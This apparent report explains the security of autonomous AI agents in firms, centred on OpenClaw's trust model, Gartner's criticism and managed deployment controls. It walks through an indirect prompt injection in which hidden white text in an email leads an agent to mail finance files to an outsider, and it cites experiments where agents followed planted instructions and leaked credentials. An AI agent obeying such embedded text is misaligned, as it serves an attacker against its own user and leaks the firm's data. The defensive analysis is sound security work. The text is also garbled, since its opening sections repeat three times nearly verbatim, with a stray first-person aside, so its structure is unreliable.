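# Security models and managed deployment of autonomous AI agents in organisations

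## What an agent product is and what a security model must state

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools to carry out a task. A chatbot can answer a question about an invoice, while an agent with the right tools can find the invoice in a mailbox, enter it in the accounts and pay it. Firms have begun to connect agents to email, files, code and payment systems, and some of the products they use for this started as personal assistants for enthusiasts. Securing agents is mostly ordinary computer security. The one unusual difficulty is that the model that picks the next action can take instructions from almost any text it reads.

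Safeguards against this are loosely called guardrails, a term that covers any limit or check on what an agent reads, says or does. They vary widely in strength. An enforced control is a limit applied by code outside the model, so it holds whatever the model outputs. For example, a mail tool might be able to send only to addresses inside the firm. An advisory check depends on a model's judgement. Examples include a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that forbids outside mail, and a second model that reviews the first one's drafts. Managed deployment means running agents under central control of identity, permissions, environment, logging and shutdown. The firm or a provider may hold that control, or they may share it.

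### How an agent works

The language model only produces text. The harness is the software that connects it to its instructions, tools, memory and execution environment. At the start of a task, the harness combines the standing instructions, a list of available tools, any relevant notes from memory and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool, such as a mailbox search for the word "invoice". The harness runs the search, adds the results to the end of the text and sends the full text back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost.

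The tools use real credentials. The harness holds a password or access token for the mailbox, and the mail server cannot distinguish an agent's request from one the account's owner made. The model can use the token through the tools without receiving it.

Memory carries text from one task to the next, so a sentence saved on Monday can affect a task on Friday. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) describes a long-term store of user preferences and accumulated knowledge alongside the record of recent conversations. Skills are installable packages that give an agent new abilities. A skill typically contains a description of when to use it, plain-language instructions and supporting files such as scripts, so it is both a program and a prompt. Unlike an ordinary app, which waits for its user to open it, an agent selects and chains skills without being asked. Goldman (2026) points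 out in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* that this can turn a small mistake in permissions into a serious one.

### From an email to an unwanted action

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. A bookkeeper, for example, might ask an agent every morning to summarise new mail and flag invoices. The agent can search the mailbox, read the finance drive and send mail.

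1. An attacker sends what looks like a supplier's query. Below the signature, in white type on a white background, a paragraph explains that the summary is incomplete until the latest bank reconciliation has gone to a certain outside address.
2. The bookkeeper makes the usual request. The model asks for new mail, and the harness fetches it with the bookkeeper's credentials and adds the attacker's email to the text.
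3. The bookkeeper's request and the attacker's paragraph now sit in the same text. If the model treats the paragraph as part of the job, its next output is a request to search the drive for the reconciliation.
4. The harness runs the search, because the agent has permission to search the drive.
5. The model asks to send a message with the file attached, and the harness sends it. The bookkeeper gets a summary, which may or may not mention any of this.

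The attack required no stolen password and no bug in the mail server or the drive. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, Ross McKerchar, chief information security officer of the security company Sophos, describes a more direct attack, in which an email simply asks the agent to reply with the contents of the password manager attached. McKerchar says multifactor authentication and network segmentation do little to prevent this, because anyone who can message the agent effectively has its permissions.

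In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, the attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the user's input to the database separately from the command. Language models have no such separation, and McKerchar doubts that prompt injection can be solved at all. Developers can only approximate the separation. The harness described in OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* page wraps outside content in markers that label it as untrusted. It also strips character sequences that some self-hosted models would read as the start of a new speaker's turn. The stripping is an enforced control, though a narrow one, while the label is advisory because it works only if the model follows it.

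Step 5 is the better place to intervene. An egress control, which limits where an agent can send data outside the firm, would keep the reconciliation inside even if the attacker fully controlled the model's choices. Security people speak of a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside. Removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft, but it does not block an email that tells the agent to delete things.

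Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or attacked tasks in which the attacker achieves the goal. The rate per task can be higher than the rate per attempt, because an attacker who can try the same task ten times needs only one success. AgentDojo, a benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs published in 2024, tests an agent in a simulated office, chat workspace, travel agency and bank, with injections planted in the data that its tools return. It scores the user's task and the attacker's task separately, which reveals defences that stop attacks only by preventing the agent from doing useful work.

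### What a security model has to state

Whether the bookkeeper's agent is secure depends on what somebody has promised about it. A security model is that promise written out, and it has to state five things:

- **Assets**: what needs protecting. For the bookkeeper, this means the finance files and the mailbox, but also the ability to send mail in the firm's name.
- **Principals and their trust**: the people, accounts and programs that can act on the system, and how far the design trusts each of them. Where trust changes there is a trust boundary, and data or requests that cross it need checking.
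- **The attacker**: what an adversary can do. Someone who can only email the firm poses a different problem from someone with a desk in the next department.
- **Properties**: what must stay true in spite of the attacker, in terms that a test could show to be false. "No file from the finance drive reaches anyone outside the firm" will do. "The agent handles data responsibly" will not.
- **The enforcing mechanism** for each property.

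A security model is coherent when every property it states has a mechanism that enforces it under the stated assumptions. A reviewer can test this by finding the mechanism for each property and checking whether it still works against an attacker with every power the model grants. Suppose a firm relies on the system prompt to keep finance files from leaving. The security model fails this test if the attacker can send mail that the agent reads, because that mail can steer the language model into ignoring the prompt. Replacing the prompt with a mail tool that sends only to internal addresses would enforce the property for mail, but an agent that also has a web browser could still paste a file into a form on an outside site.

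Coherence is a modest standard. The code that implements a coherent model may have bugs, and the model's assumptions may be false where the product runs. A developer can also easily make a model coherent by promising very little.

### OpenClaw and its trust model

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) lists its earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. People talk to it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar services, and it can manage files, operate a browser and run shell commands, the typed instructions that control an operating system. It spread very fast, and Wang and colleagues report more than 330,000 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-hosting site GitHub. The OpenClaw Foundation, an independent non-profit, now looks after the project. OpenClaw's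 own FAQ lists OpenAI as one of several donors and as Steinberger's employer, and states that donors do not direct the work.

The central component is the gateway, an always-on process that holds the chat connections, credentials, configuration and policy. It passes messages to one or more agents and can run commands on its own machine or on paired devices, which the project calls nodes.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* draws one trust boundary around each gateway. Within that boundary it supports a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines or operating-system accounts. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority, and anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration counts as a trusted operator. By default, an agent outside a sandbox (an isolated environment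 that limits the files, processes and networks its code can reach) can read and search every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. Shell commands also run on the host without an approval prompt by default, which the document calls "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself".

They also close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack bypasses a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. I think the reasoning is sound, though it looks evasive at first.

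## What an agent product is and what a security model must state

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools to carry out a task. A chatbot can answer a question about an invoice, but an agent with the right tools can also open the mailbox, find the invoice, enter it in the accounts and pay it. Firms have begun to connect agents to email, files, code and payment systems. Some of the products they use started out as personal assistants for enthusiasts. Securing such agents is mostly ordinary computer security. The unusual difficulty is that the model, which picks the next action, can take instructions from almost any text it reads.

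Safeguards against this are loosely called guardrails, a term that covers any limit or check on what an agent reads, says or does. They vary widely in strength. An enforced control is a limit that code outside the model applies, so it holds whatever the model decides. An example is a mail tool that can send only to addresses inside the firm. An advisory check depends on a model's judgement. Examples include a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that forbids outside mail, and a second model that reviews the first one's drafts. Managed deployment means running agents under central control of identity, permissions, environment, logging and shutdown. The firm or a provider can hold that control, or they can share it.

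### How an agent works

The language model only produces text. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools, memory and execution environment. At the start of a task, the harness combines the standing instructions, a list of available tools, any relevant notes from memory and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool, such as a mailbox search for the word "invoice". The harness runs the search, appends the results to the text and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost.

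The tools act with real credentials. The harness holds a password or access token for the mailbox, and the mail server generally cannot distinguish an agent's request from the account owner's. The model can use the credential through the tools without receiving it as input.

Memory carries text from one task to another, so a sentence saved on Monday can affect a task on Friday. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes a record of recent conversations and a long-term store of user preferences and accumulated knowledge. Skills are installable packages that give an agent new abilities. A skill typically contains a description of when to use it, instructions in plain language and supporting files such as scripts, so it is both a program and a prompt. Unlike an ordinary app, which waits for its user to open it, an agent selects skills and chains them together on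 its own. *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) points out that this can turn a small mistake in permissions into a serious one.

### From an email to an unwanted action

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. A bookkeeper might ask an agent every morning to summarise new mail and flag invoices. The agent can search the mailbox, read the finance drive and send mail.

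1. An attacker sends what looks like a supplier's query. Below the signature, in white type on a white background, a paragraph explains that the summary is incomplete until the latest bank reconciliation has gone to a certain outside address.
2. The bookkeeper makes the usual request. The model asks for new mail, and the harness fetches it with the bookkeeper's credentials and adds the attacker's email to the text.
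3. The bookkeeper's request and the attacker's paragraph now sit in the same text. If the model treats the paragraph as part of the job, its next output is a request to search the drive for the reconciliation.
4. The harness runs the search, because the agent has permission to search the drive.
5. The model asks to send a message with the file attached, and the harness sends it. The bookkeeper gets a summary, which may or may not mention any of this.

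The attack required no stolen password and no bug in the mail server or the drive. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, McKerchar, the chief information security officer of the security company Sophos, imagines a blunter attack in which an email simply asks the agent to reply with the contents of the password manager attached. Multifactor authentication and a segmented network do little to prevent this, since anyone who can message the agent effectively has its permissions.

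SQL injection is an older kind of injection attack in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers stop it with parameterised queries, which send the user's input to the database separately from the command. Language models have no such separation, and McKerchar thinks it unclear whether prompt injection is solvable at all. To approximate a solution, the harness described in OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* page wraps outside content in markers that label it as untrusted. It also strips character sequences that some self-hosted models would interpret as the start of a new speaker's turn. The stripping is an enforced but narrow control, while the label is advisory because it works only if the model follows it.

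Step 5 is the better place to intervene. An egress control, which limits the outside destinations to which an agent can send data, would keep the reconciliation inside the firm even if the attacker fully controlled the model's choices. Security practitioners call the combination of private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside a "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of theft, but it does not block an email that tells the agent to delete things.

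Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves the goal. The two rates can differ when an attacker can try the same task repeatedly, because one success in ten attempts is enough to compromise the task. AgentDojo, a benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs published in 2024, tests agents in a simulated office, chat workspace, travel agency and bank, and plants injections in the data that their tools return. It scores the user's task and the attacker's task separately, which exposes defences that stop attacks only by making the agent useless.

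### What a security model has to state

Whether the bookkeeper's agent is secure depends on what somebody has promised about it. A security model is that promise written out, and it has to state five things:

- The assets, or what needs protecting. For the bookkeeper these include the finance files and the mailbox, but also the ability to send mail in the firm's name.
- The principals, meaning the people, accounts and programs that can act on the system, and how far the design trusts each of them. Where trust changes there is a trust boundary, and data or requests that cross it need checking.
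- What an attacker can do. Someone who can only email the firm poses a different problem from someone with a desk in the next department.
- The properties that must hold in spite of the attacker, in terms that a test could show to be false. "No file from the finance drive reaches anyone outside the firm" will do. "The agent handles data responsibly" will not.
- The mechanism that enforces each property.

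A security model is coherent when every property it claims has a mechanism that enforces it under the stated assumptions. A reviewer can test each property by checking whether its mechanism still works when the attacker uses every power the security model grants. Suppose a firm relies on the system prompt to keep finance files inside the firm, and the attacker can send mail that the agent reads. The mail can steer the language model away from the prompt, so the security model fails. Replacing the prompt with a mail tool that sends only to internal addresses fixes this for mail, but an agent that also has a web browser can still leak a file by pasting it into a form on an outside site.

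Coherence is a modest standard. The code that implements a coherent model may have bugs, and the model's assumptions may be false where the product runs. A developer can also achieve coherence easily by promising very little.

### OpenClaw and its trust model

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026). People talk to it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar services, and it can manage files, operate a browser and run shell commands, the typed instructions that control an operating system. It spread very fast, and Wang and colleagues report that it has more than 330,000 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-hosting site GitHub. An independent non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now looks after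 the project. According to the OpenClaw FAQ, OpenAI is one of several donors and employs Steinberger, but donors do not direct the work.

The central component is the gateway, an always-on process that holds the chat connections, credentials, configuration and policy. It passes messages to one or more agents and can run commands on its own machine or on paired devices, which the project calls nodes.

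OpenClaw's *Security trust model* draws one trust boundary around each gateway, which supports either a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines or operating-system accounts. Everyone who can message a tool-using agent shares that agent's authority, and anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration counts as a trusted operator. By default, an agent outside a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and networks its code can reach) can read and search every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. Shell commands also run on the host without an approval prompt by default, which the developers call "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself".

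They also close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack bypasses a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. This follows from how they rank their defences. They first decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and consider the model last, assuming that an attacker can manipulate it. Showing that the model can be manipulated therefore only confirms their assumption and does not reveal a flaw in the security boundary.

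Measured against the five requirements, this is a better document than many commercial vendors publish about their agents.

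## What an agent product is and what a security model must state

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools to carry out a task. A chatbot can answer a question about an invoice, but an agent with the right tools can find the invoice in a mailbox, enter it in the accounts and pay it. Firms have begun to connect agents to email, files, code and payment systems, and some of the products they use began as personal assistants for enthusiasts. Securing such agents is mostly ordinary computer security. The unusual difficulty is that the model choosing the next action can take instructions from almost any text it reads.

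Safeguards against this are loosely called guardrails, a term that covers any limit or check on what an agent reads, says or does. Guardrails vary greatly in strength. An enforced control is a limit that code outside the model applies, so it holds whatever the model outputs. For example, a mail tool might be able to send only to addresses inside the firm. An advisory check depends on a model's judgement. Examples include a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that forbids outside mail, and a second model that reviews the first one's drafts. Managed deployment means running agents under central control of identity, permissions, environment, logging and shutdown, whether that control is held by the firm, a provider or both.

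### How an agent works

The language model only produces text. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools, memory and execution environment. At the start of a task, the harness combines the standing instructions, a list of available tools, any relevant notes from memory and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool, such as a mailbox search for "invoice". The harness runs the search, adds the results to the end of the text and sends the full text back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost.

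The tools act with real credentials. The harness holds a password or access token for the mailbox, and the model can use it without seeing it. The mail server generally cannot distinguish an agent's request from the account owner's.

Memory carries text from one task to the next, so a sentence stored on Monday can affect a task on Friday. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, describe a long-term store of user preferences and accumulated knowledge alongside the record of recent conversations. Skills are installable packages that give an agent new abilities. A skill typically contains a description of when to use it, instructions in plain language and supporting files such as scripts, so it is both a program and a prompt. Unlike an ordinary app, which runs when its user opens it, an agent selects skills and chains them together on its own. Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw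 is the bad boy of AI agents*, points out that a small mistake in permissions can therefore grow into a serious one.

### From an email to an unwanted action

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. A bookkeeper might ask an agent every morning to summarise new mail and flag invoices. The agent can search the mailbox, read the finance drive and send mail.

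1. An attacker sends what looks like a supplier's query. Below the signature, in white type on a white background, a paragraph explains that the summary is incomplete until the latest bank reconciliation has gone to a certain outside address.
2. The bookkeeper makes the usual request. The model asks for new mail, and the harness fetches it with the bookkeeper's credentials and adds the attacker's email to the text.
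3. The bookkeeper's request and the attacker's paragraph now sit in the same text. If the model treats the paragraph as part of the job, its next output is a request to search the drive for the reconciliation.
4. The harness runs the search, because the agent has permission to search the drive.
5. The model asks to send a message with the file attached, and the harness sends it. The bookkeeper gets a summary, which may or may not mention any of this.

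The attack needed no stolen password and no bug in the mail server or the drive. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, McKerchar, the chief information security officer of the security company Sophos, imagines a more direct attack, in which an email asks the agent to reply with the contents of the password manager attached. Multifactor authentication and a segmented network do little to stop such attacks, since anyone who can message the agent effectively has its permissions.

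In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, the attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers stop it with parameterised queries, which send the user's input to the database separately from the command. Language models have no such separation, and McKerchar thinks it is unclear whether prompt injection can be solved at all. Developers use partial defences. The harness described in OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* page, for example, wraps outside content in markers that label it as untrusted. It also strips character sequences that some self-hosted models would read as the start of a new speaker's turn. The stripping is an enforced but narrow control, while the label is advisory because it works only if the model heeds it.

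Step 5 is the better place to intervene. An egress control, which limits where an agent can send data outside the firm, would keep the reconciliation inside even if the attacker fully controlled the model's choices. Security practitioners call the combination of private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three blocks this kind of theft, but does not block an email that tells the agent to delete things.

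Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or attacked tasks in which the attacker achieves the goal. The rate per task can be higher than the rate per attempt, because an attacker who can try the same task ten times needs only one success. AgentDojo, a benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs published in 2024, tests an agent in a simulated office, chat workspace, travel agency and bank, and plants injections in the data that its tools return. It scores the user's task and the attacker's task separately, which exposes defences that stop attacks only by making the agent useless.

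### What a security model has to state

Whether the bookkeeper's agent is secure depends on what somebody has promised about it. A security model is that promise written out, and it has to state five things:

- The assets, or what needs protecting. For the bookkeeper these include the finance files and the mailbox, but also the ability to send mail in the firm's name.
- The principals, meaning the people, accounts and programs that can act on the system, and how far the design trusts each of them. Where trust changes there is a trust boundary, and data or requests that cross it need checking.
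- What an attacker can do. Someone who can only email the firm poses a different problem from someone with a desk in the next department.
- The properties that must hold in spite of the attacker, in terms that a test could show to be false. "No file from the finance drive reaches anyone outside the firm" will do. "The agent handles data responsibly" will not.
- The mechanism that enforces each property.

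A security model is coherent when every property it claims has a mechanism that enforces it under the stated assumptions. A reviewer can test this by finding the mechanism for each property and asking whether it still works when the attacker has every power the security model grants. For example, a firm might rely on the system prompt to keep finance files inside. If the attacker can send mail that the agent reads, that mail can steer the language model away from obeying the prompt, and the security model fails. Replacing the prompt with a mail tool that sends only to internal addresses fixes this for mail. But if the agent also has a web browser, it can paste the file into a form on an outside site, so the property is still not enforced.

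Coherence is a modest standard. A security model can be coherent even if the code that implements it has bugs or its assumptions are false where the product runs. A developer can also easily achieve coherence by promising very little.

### OpenClaw and its trust model

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot (University of Toronto, *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, 2026). People talk to it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and similar services, and it can manage files, operate a browser and run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). It spread very fast, and Wang and colleagues report more than 330,000 stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-hosting site GitHub. An independent non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now looks after the project. According to the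 OpenClaw FAQ, OpenAI is one of several donors and employs Steinberger, but donors do not direct the work.

The central component is the gateway, an always-on process that holds the chat connections, credentials, configuration and policy. It passes messages to one or more agents and can run commands on its own machine or on paired devices, which the project calls nodes.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* draws one trust boundary around each gateway, within which it supports a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines or operating-system accounts. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority, and anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration counts as a trusted operator. By default, an agent outside a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the files,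 processes and networks its code can reach) can read and search every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. Shell commands run on the host without an approval prompt, a default that the document calls "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself".

They also close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack bypasses a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. This rule follows from the order of their defences. They first decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and last consider the model, which they assume an attacker can manipulate. Demonstrating such a manipulation therefore confirms their assumption but doesn't reveal a hole in the security boundary.

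For one person on one machine, the security model passes the coherence test. The developers claim few properties, and an enforced control backs each one. The gateway authenticates callers, so those without credentials cannot operate it. A stranger who sends a direct message normally receives a pairing code, and the agent ignores the stranger until the operator approves the code. If the operator has switched on a sandbox, the harness rejects attempts to run commands on the host. The developers do not claim that users are isolated from one another or that the language model resists prompt injection.

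The OpenClaw developers advise designing the system so that a manipulated model has a limited blast radius, meaning the harm an agent can still cause after all enforced controls are in place. In a default installation, however, the sandbox is off, and a manipulated agent can do more or less whatever the gateway's account on that machine can do, plus whatever the connected services permit. The advice is sound for operators, but the default product has no mechanism for limiting the blast radius. The developers evidently mean the statement as advice, since their list of things they do not claim begins with sandboxing and approvals being off by default.

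Even a coherent security model leaves a single owner exposed to prompt injection. In a May 2026 version of the security guide, the OpenClaw developers warn that injection can arrive through web pages, emails and attachments even if only the owner can message the agent. An owner who connects an inbox has the same problem as the bookkeeper, and has accepted it by running the agent on its default settings.

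### Gartner's verdict and the developers' case

Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies on technology, warned about OpenClaw in late January 2026, according to longform.social. Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026) reports that Gartner called the product's security risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default". Gartner was largely concerned about shadow deployment, where employees install a tool without the security team's knowledge. Each installation gathers keys and tokens for many services in one place, so anyone who compromises the host gets them all. Security Boulevard adds that OpenClaw often stored these credentials in plain text.

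Gartner's description "insecure by default" was fair for the early product, even with a single owner. Kaspersky's *OpenClaw threats* reports that authentication was off by default and that the product automatically trusted any connection from the same machine. Automatic trust is dangerous behind a reverse proxy, a server that relays outside traffic, because the relayed requests appear to be local. The trust model depends on the gateway identifying each caller, which it cannot do without authentication.

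The developers' case is that they built a personal assistant and described it as one. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), a page from 7 January 2026, calls the software "both a product and an experiment" and warns that no setup is perfectly secure. An assistant that stops to ask before every command is much less useful, and the owner of the machine and the data is entitled to accept weaker security in exchange. OpenClaw's *Security* overview describes the defaults as conservative. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, most chat services require pairing, and the agent joins only the group chats that the operator has listed. The stated exceptions are container images, which listen on the network by default, and a few workspace channels, which trust every member. Agents with the messaging tool can also send messages across conversations and chat services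 unless the operator restricts them, which matters for step 5 of the bookkeeper's morning.

The two sides disagree less about the software than about who is using it. Gartner was considering an employee who brings the firm's credentials into a one-person trust boundary, and its verdict was right for that case because the employee cannot accept the risk on the firm's behalf. The developers can fairly reply that they never offered the product for that use, but a warning in the documentation does not change what an installation does. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Goldman that the project tries to keep users alert but that most of them are still unlikely to understand the problems fully. Forrester's post *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* makes a similar distinction between users, describing such tools as magical to an individual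 but terrifying in an enterprise threat model. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* uses a case study by IMDA, another Singaporean government body, to argue that a firm should accept the risks of broader capabilities deliberately rather than by default.

### What has changed since launch

Access to the gateway is much tighter than it was. Abinaya reported for Cyber Security News that version 2026.2.12, released in February, made installations generate authentication tokens automatically and reject access without them. By May the gateway refused connections if nobody had configured authentication. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that version 2.0, released at the end of August, stops any network installation that would expose the gateway without authentication.

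The intended audience has widened over the same months. The guide of 26 February, also titled OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), assumed a personal assistant with one user. In May the developers still put the single user first, but accepted a company agent if everyone using it belonged to one trust boundary. By July the guide opened by addressing a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Version 2.0 then added shared cloud sessions, in which an owner decides who may read, suggest changes or take part. According to Pogorelec, the developers say plainly that these controls are not a security boundary.

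What an agent can do after receiving a message has changed much less. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* still describes the product out of the box as an assistant for one trusted operator, and says that an enterprise security posture requires explicit configuration. OpenClaw's developers publish such a configuration, and others, including NVIDIA, distribute hardened versions. Knowing that a firm runs OpenClaw is therefore of little use in judging its security without also knowing the version and settings.

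### The same agent in an office channel

Imagine a firm that follows OpenClaw's *Team setup* guide and adds the agent to one Slack channel, where it replies only to people who mention it. Sales, finance and two contractors use the channel. Finance connects its drive to the agent, and sales connects the customer database. Under the firm's existing rules, only finance may see salaries.

A contractor asks the agent for the highest salary in the company. The agent may well look up the figure and post it without any control failing, because the contractor is an allowed sender and the agent can read the drive. A model might decline, but that would be only an advisory check, which the firm could not rely on. In the May guide, the OpenClaw developers describe this situation under the heading "Shared Slack workspace: real risk": any allowed sender can trigger tool calls and could use them to extract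 files or credentials that the agent can reach.

Outsiders can steer the agent even if everyone in the channel is honest. When a salesperson pastes in a customer's email and asks for a draft reply, the customer's text can steer an agent that has access to the finance drive. The May guide also describes a default under which quoted replies and thread history reach the model even when they come from people not on the list of allowed senders.

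The problem is the phrase "mutually trusting team". Colleagues can trust each other completely and still have different permissions, as when sales staff cannot open the payroll. OpenClaw's model holds in the channel only if every member is entitled to everything the agent can read and do, and few office channels meet that condition. The firm expects each person to reach only what their role permits, but a shared gateway does not enforce this. OpenClaw's named roles help in part, since they can restrict which agents and sessions a person uses and force a guest's sessions into a sandbox. However, the OpenClaw developers describe these roles as collaboration guardrails inside the boundary.

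The firm can fix this by dividing agents according to authority. One gateway would serve finance staff and have access to the finance drive, and another would serve sales and have access to the customer database and nothing else. For a company agent, the developers also recommend a dedicated machine and accounts, with no personal logins. The firm would lose an agent that could answer questions across departments, which was probably part of the attraction. Shea-Blymyer called this the fundamental tension in such systems, which become more interesting and more dangerous with every bit of access.

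### Residual risk and the meaning of "safe"

After the split, an injected email could still lead the sales agent to leak customer records. This is residual risk, the risk that remains after the firm has applied its controls. According to OpenClaw Playbook's *OpenClaw Security*, a third-party guide, OpenClaw's own threat model rates the residual risk as critical for direct prompt injection and high for indirect injection, because the model may follow injected instructions despite the wrapping around outside content.

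Such ratings describe the attack in general, but a firm needs to know what harm it could do in a particular use. McKerchar would run OpenClaw only in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data. Suppose an agent there reads public security bulletins and writes a digest. A successful injection would produce a bad digest, whereas in the shared channel the same injection, against the same model and with the same attack success rate, could publish the payroll. Almost anyone might accept the first deployment and almost no one the second, even though the software and the attacker are the same.

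"Safe" therefore has to mean safe for a stated use. A checkable safety claim specifies the agent's version and configuration, the people who can reach it, the data and tools it holds, the attacker it has to withstand and the harm that remains possible. It also specifies a risk owner, the person or body with the authority to accept that harm and the duty to answer for it. A hobbyist running OpenClaw at home is both operator and risk owner, while an employee who installs it on a work laptop is only the operator.

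## How managed deployment works, control by control

An employee who installs an agent on a work laptop also decides, usually without thinking, which accounts the agent logs in with, what its code can reach and who could stop it. Managed deployment moves those decisions to people with the authority to make them, and enforces most of them with software that the agent cannot edit. A firm assembles these controls from identity systems, network equipment and business rules that it mostly has already, plus a few agent-specific parts, because it can't buy them all as one product.

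### Who runs which part

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for security chiefs, sorts deployments by who operates the agent and where its harness runs. In an enterprise-managed deployment, the firm runs the harness on its own infrastructure and rents only the model. The provider still receives and processes whatever text the harness sends. In a platform-managed deployment, the provider runs the harness too. A hybrid deployment splits the work, typically with the harness at the provider and the tools inside the firm's network. The usual division looks like this:

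| | Enterprise-managed | Platform-managed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Firm | Provider | Usually provider |
| Credentials | Firm issues and stores them | Provider may store them; firm decides what they permit | Each side protects the ones it holds |
| Isolation | Firm | Provider | Firm for the sandbox, provider for its own service |
| Logs | Firm | Provider for the agent's run, firm for its own systems | Both, and somebody has to join them up |
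| Shutdown | Firm stops the process and revokes access | Firm uses the provider's stop control and revokes access to its own systems | Either side can halt its part |

Even on a provider's platform, the firm decides who may start an agent, which data it may use and when a person must approve an action. OpenAI adds that the firm remains responsible for connectors it operates, including when a remote agent calls them.

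Anthropic's Managed Agents service offers a hybrid option, described in *New in Claude Managed Agents*, in which the agent loop stays on Anthropic's infrastructure while tools run on the customer's machines or at a sandbox company such as Cloudflare. Under Anthropic's *Security model*, the customer must harden the sandbox image, which Anthropic does not inspect, and restrict the sandbox's network access. Stored files and repositories stay within the customer's perimeter, as the announcement promises. However, Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains that tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic so that the model can read the results, including the text of any invoice the agent opens and returns.

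### Hosting an agent without managing it

IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), the Singaporean case study, recommends running OpenClaw on a dedicated device or separate cloud instance because this protects the employee's laptop. But cloud machines have access of their own, such as keys in environment variables (settings that every program on the machine can read) and routes to internal services. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls this "ambient authority" because an agent acquires it merely by running there. In one of Goel's scenarios, every component works as designed, yet a coding agent follows instructions hidden in a project's documentation and runs shell commands that send the machine's credentials to an attacker.

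Goel also ran a small experiment with an agent built on GPT-5.1, testing it without defences in four scenarios, ten times each. In one scenario, the agent used the shell in 40% of runs when it needed only file access. In another, it followed instructions planted in a repository in 90% of runs. In the other two, which involved secrets in the environment and a script that sent secrets out, it behaved unsafely every time. Simple measures such as removing secrets from the environment reduced the rates substantially. Goel built the scenarios to expose the problem, so the rates don't indicate how often it occurs in ordinary use, but they do show that a bare execution environment does little to prevent unsafe behaviour.

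Cloud companies that host OpenClaw give similar warnings. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on managing agent risk, cite Huawei Cloud's warning that an attacker who compromises an unisolated OpenClaw gains full control of its host. Huawei recommends a private network with separate subnets and tells customers not to save time by granting permissions with a single click. A hosted machine puts a boundary around the agent, but the firm still has to give the agent an identity, limit its task and assign somebody to watch it.

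### An identity and a task

An organisation can rebuild the bookkeeper's assistant as a managed invoice agent. Suppose the bookkeeper asks it to pay the invoices that match open purchase orders. The agent has to read the invoices mailbox, look up orders in the accounts system, confirm from correspondence that the goods arrived, and submit payments.

The request reaches an identity service with two pieces of evidence. The firm's single sign-on confirms the bookkeeper's identity, and the infrastructure confirms which program is running. The service checks that the bookkeeper may use this agent and that the program is the version the firm approved. It then gives the agent an identity separate from the bookkeeper's.

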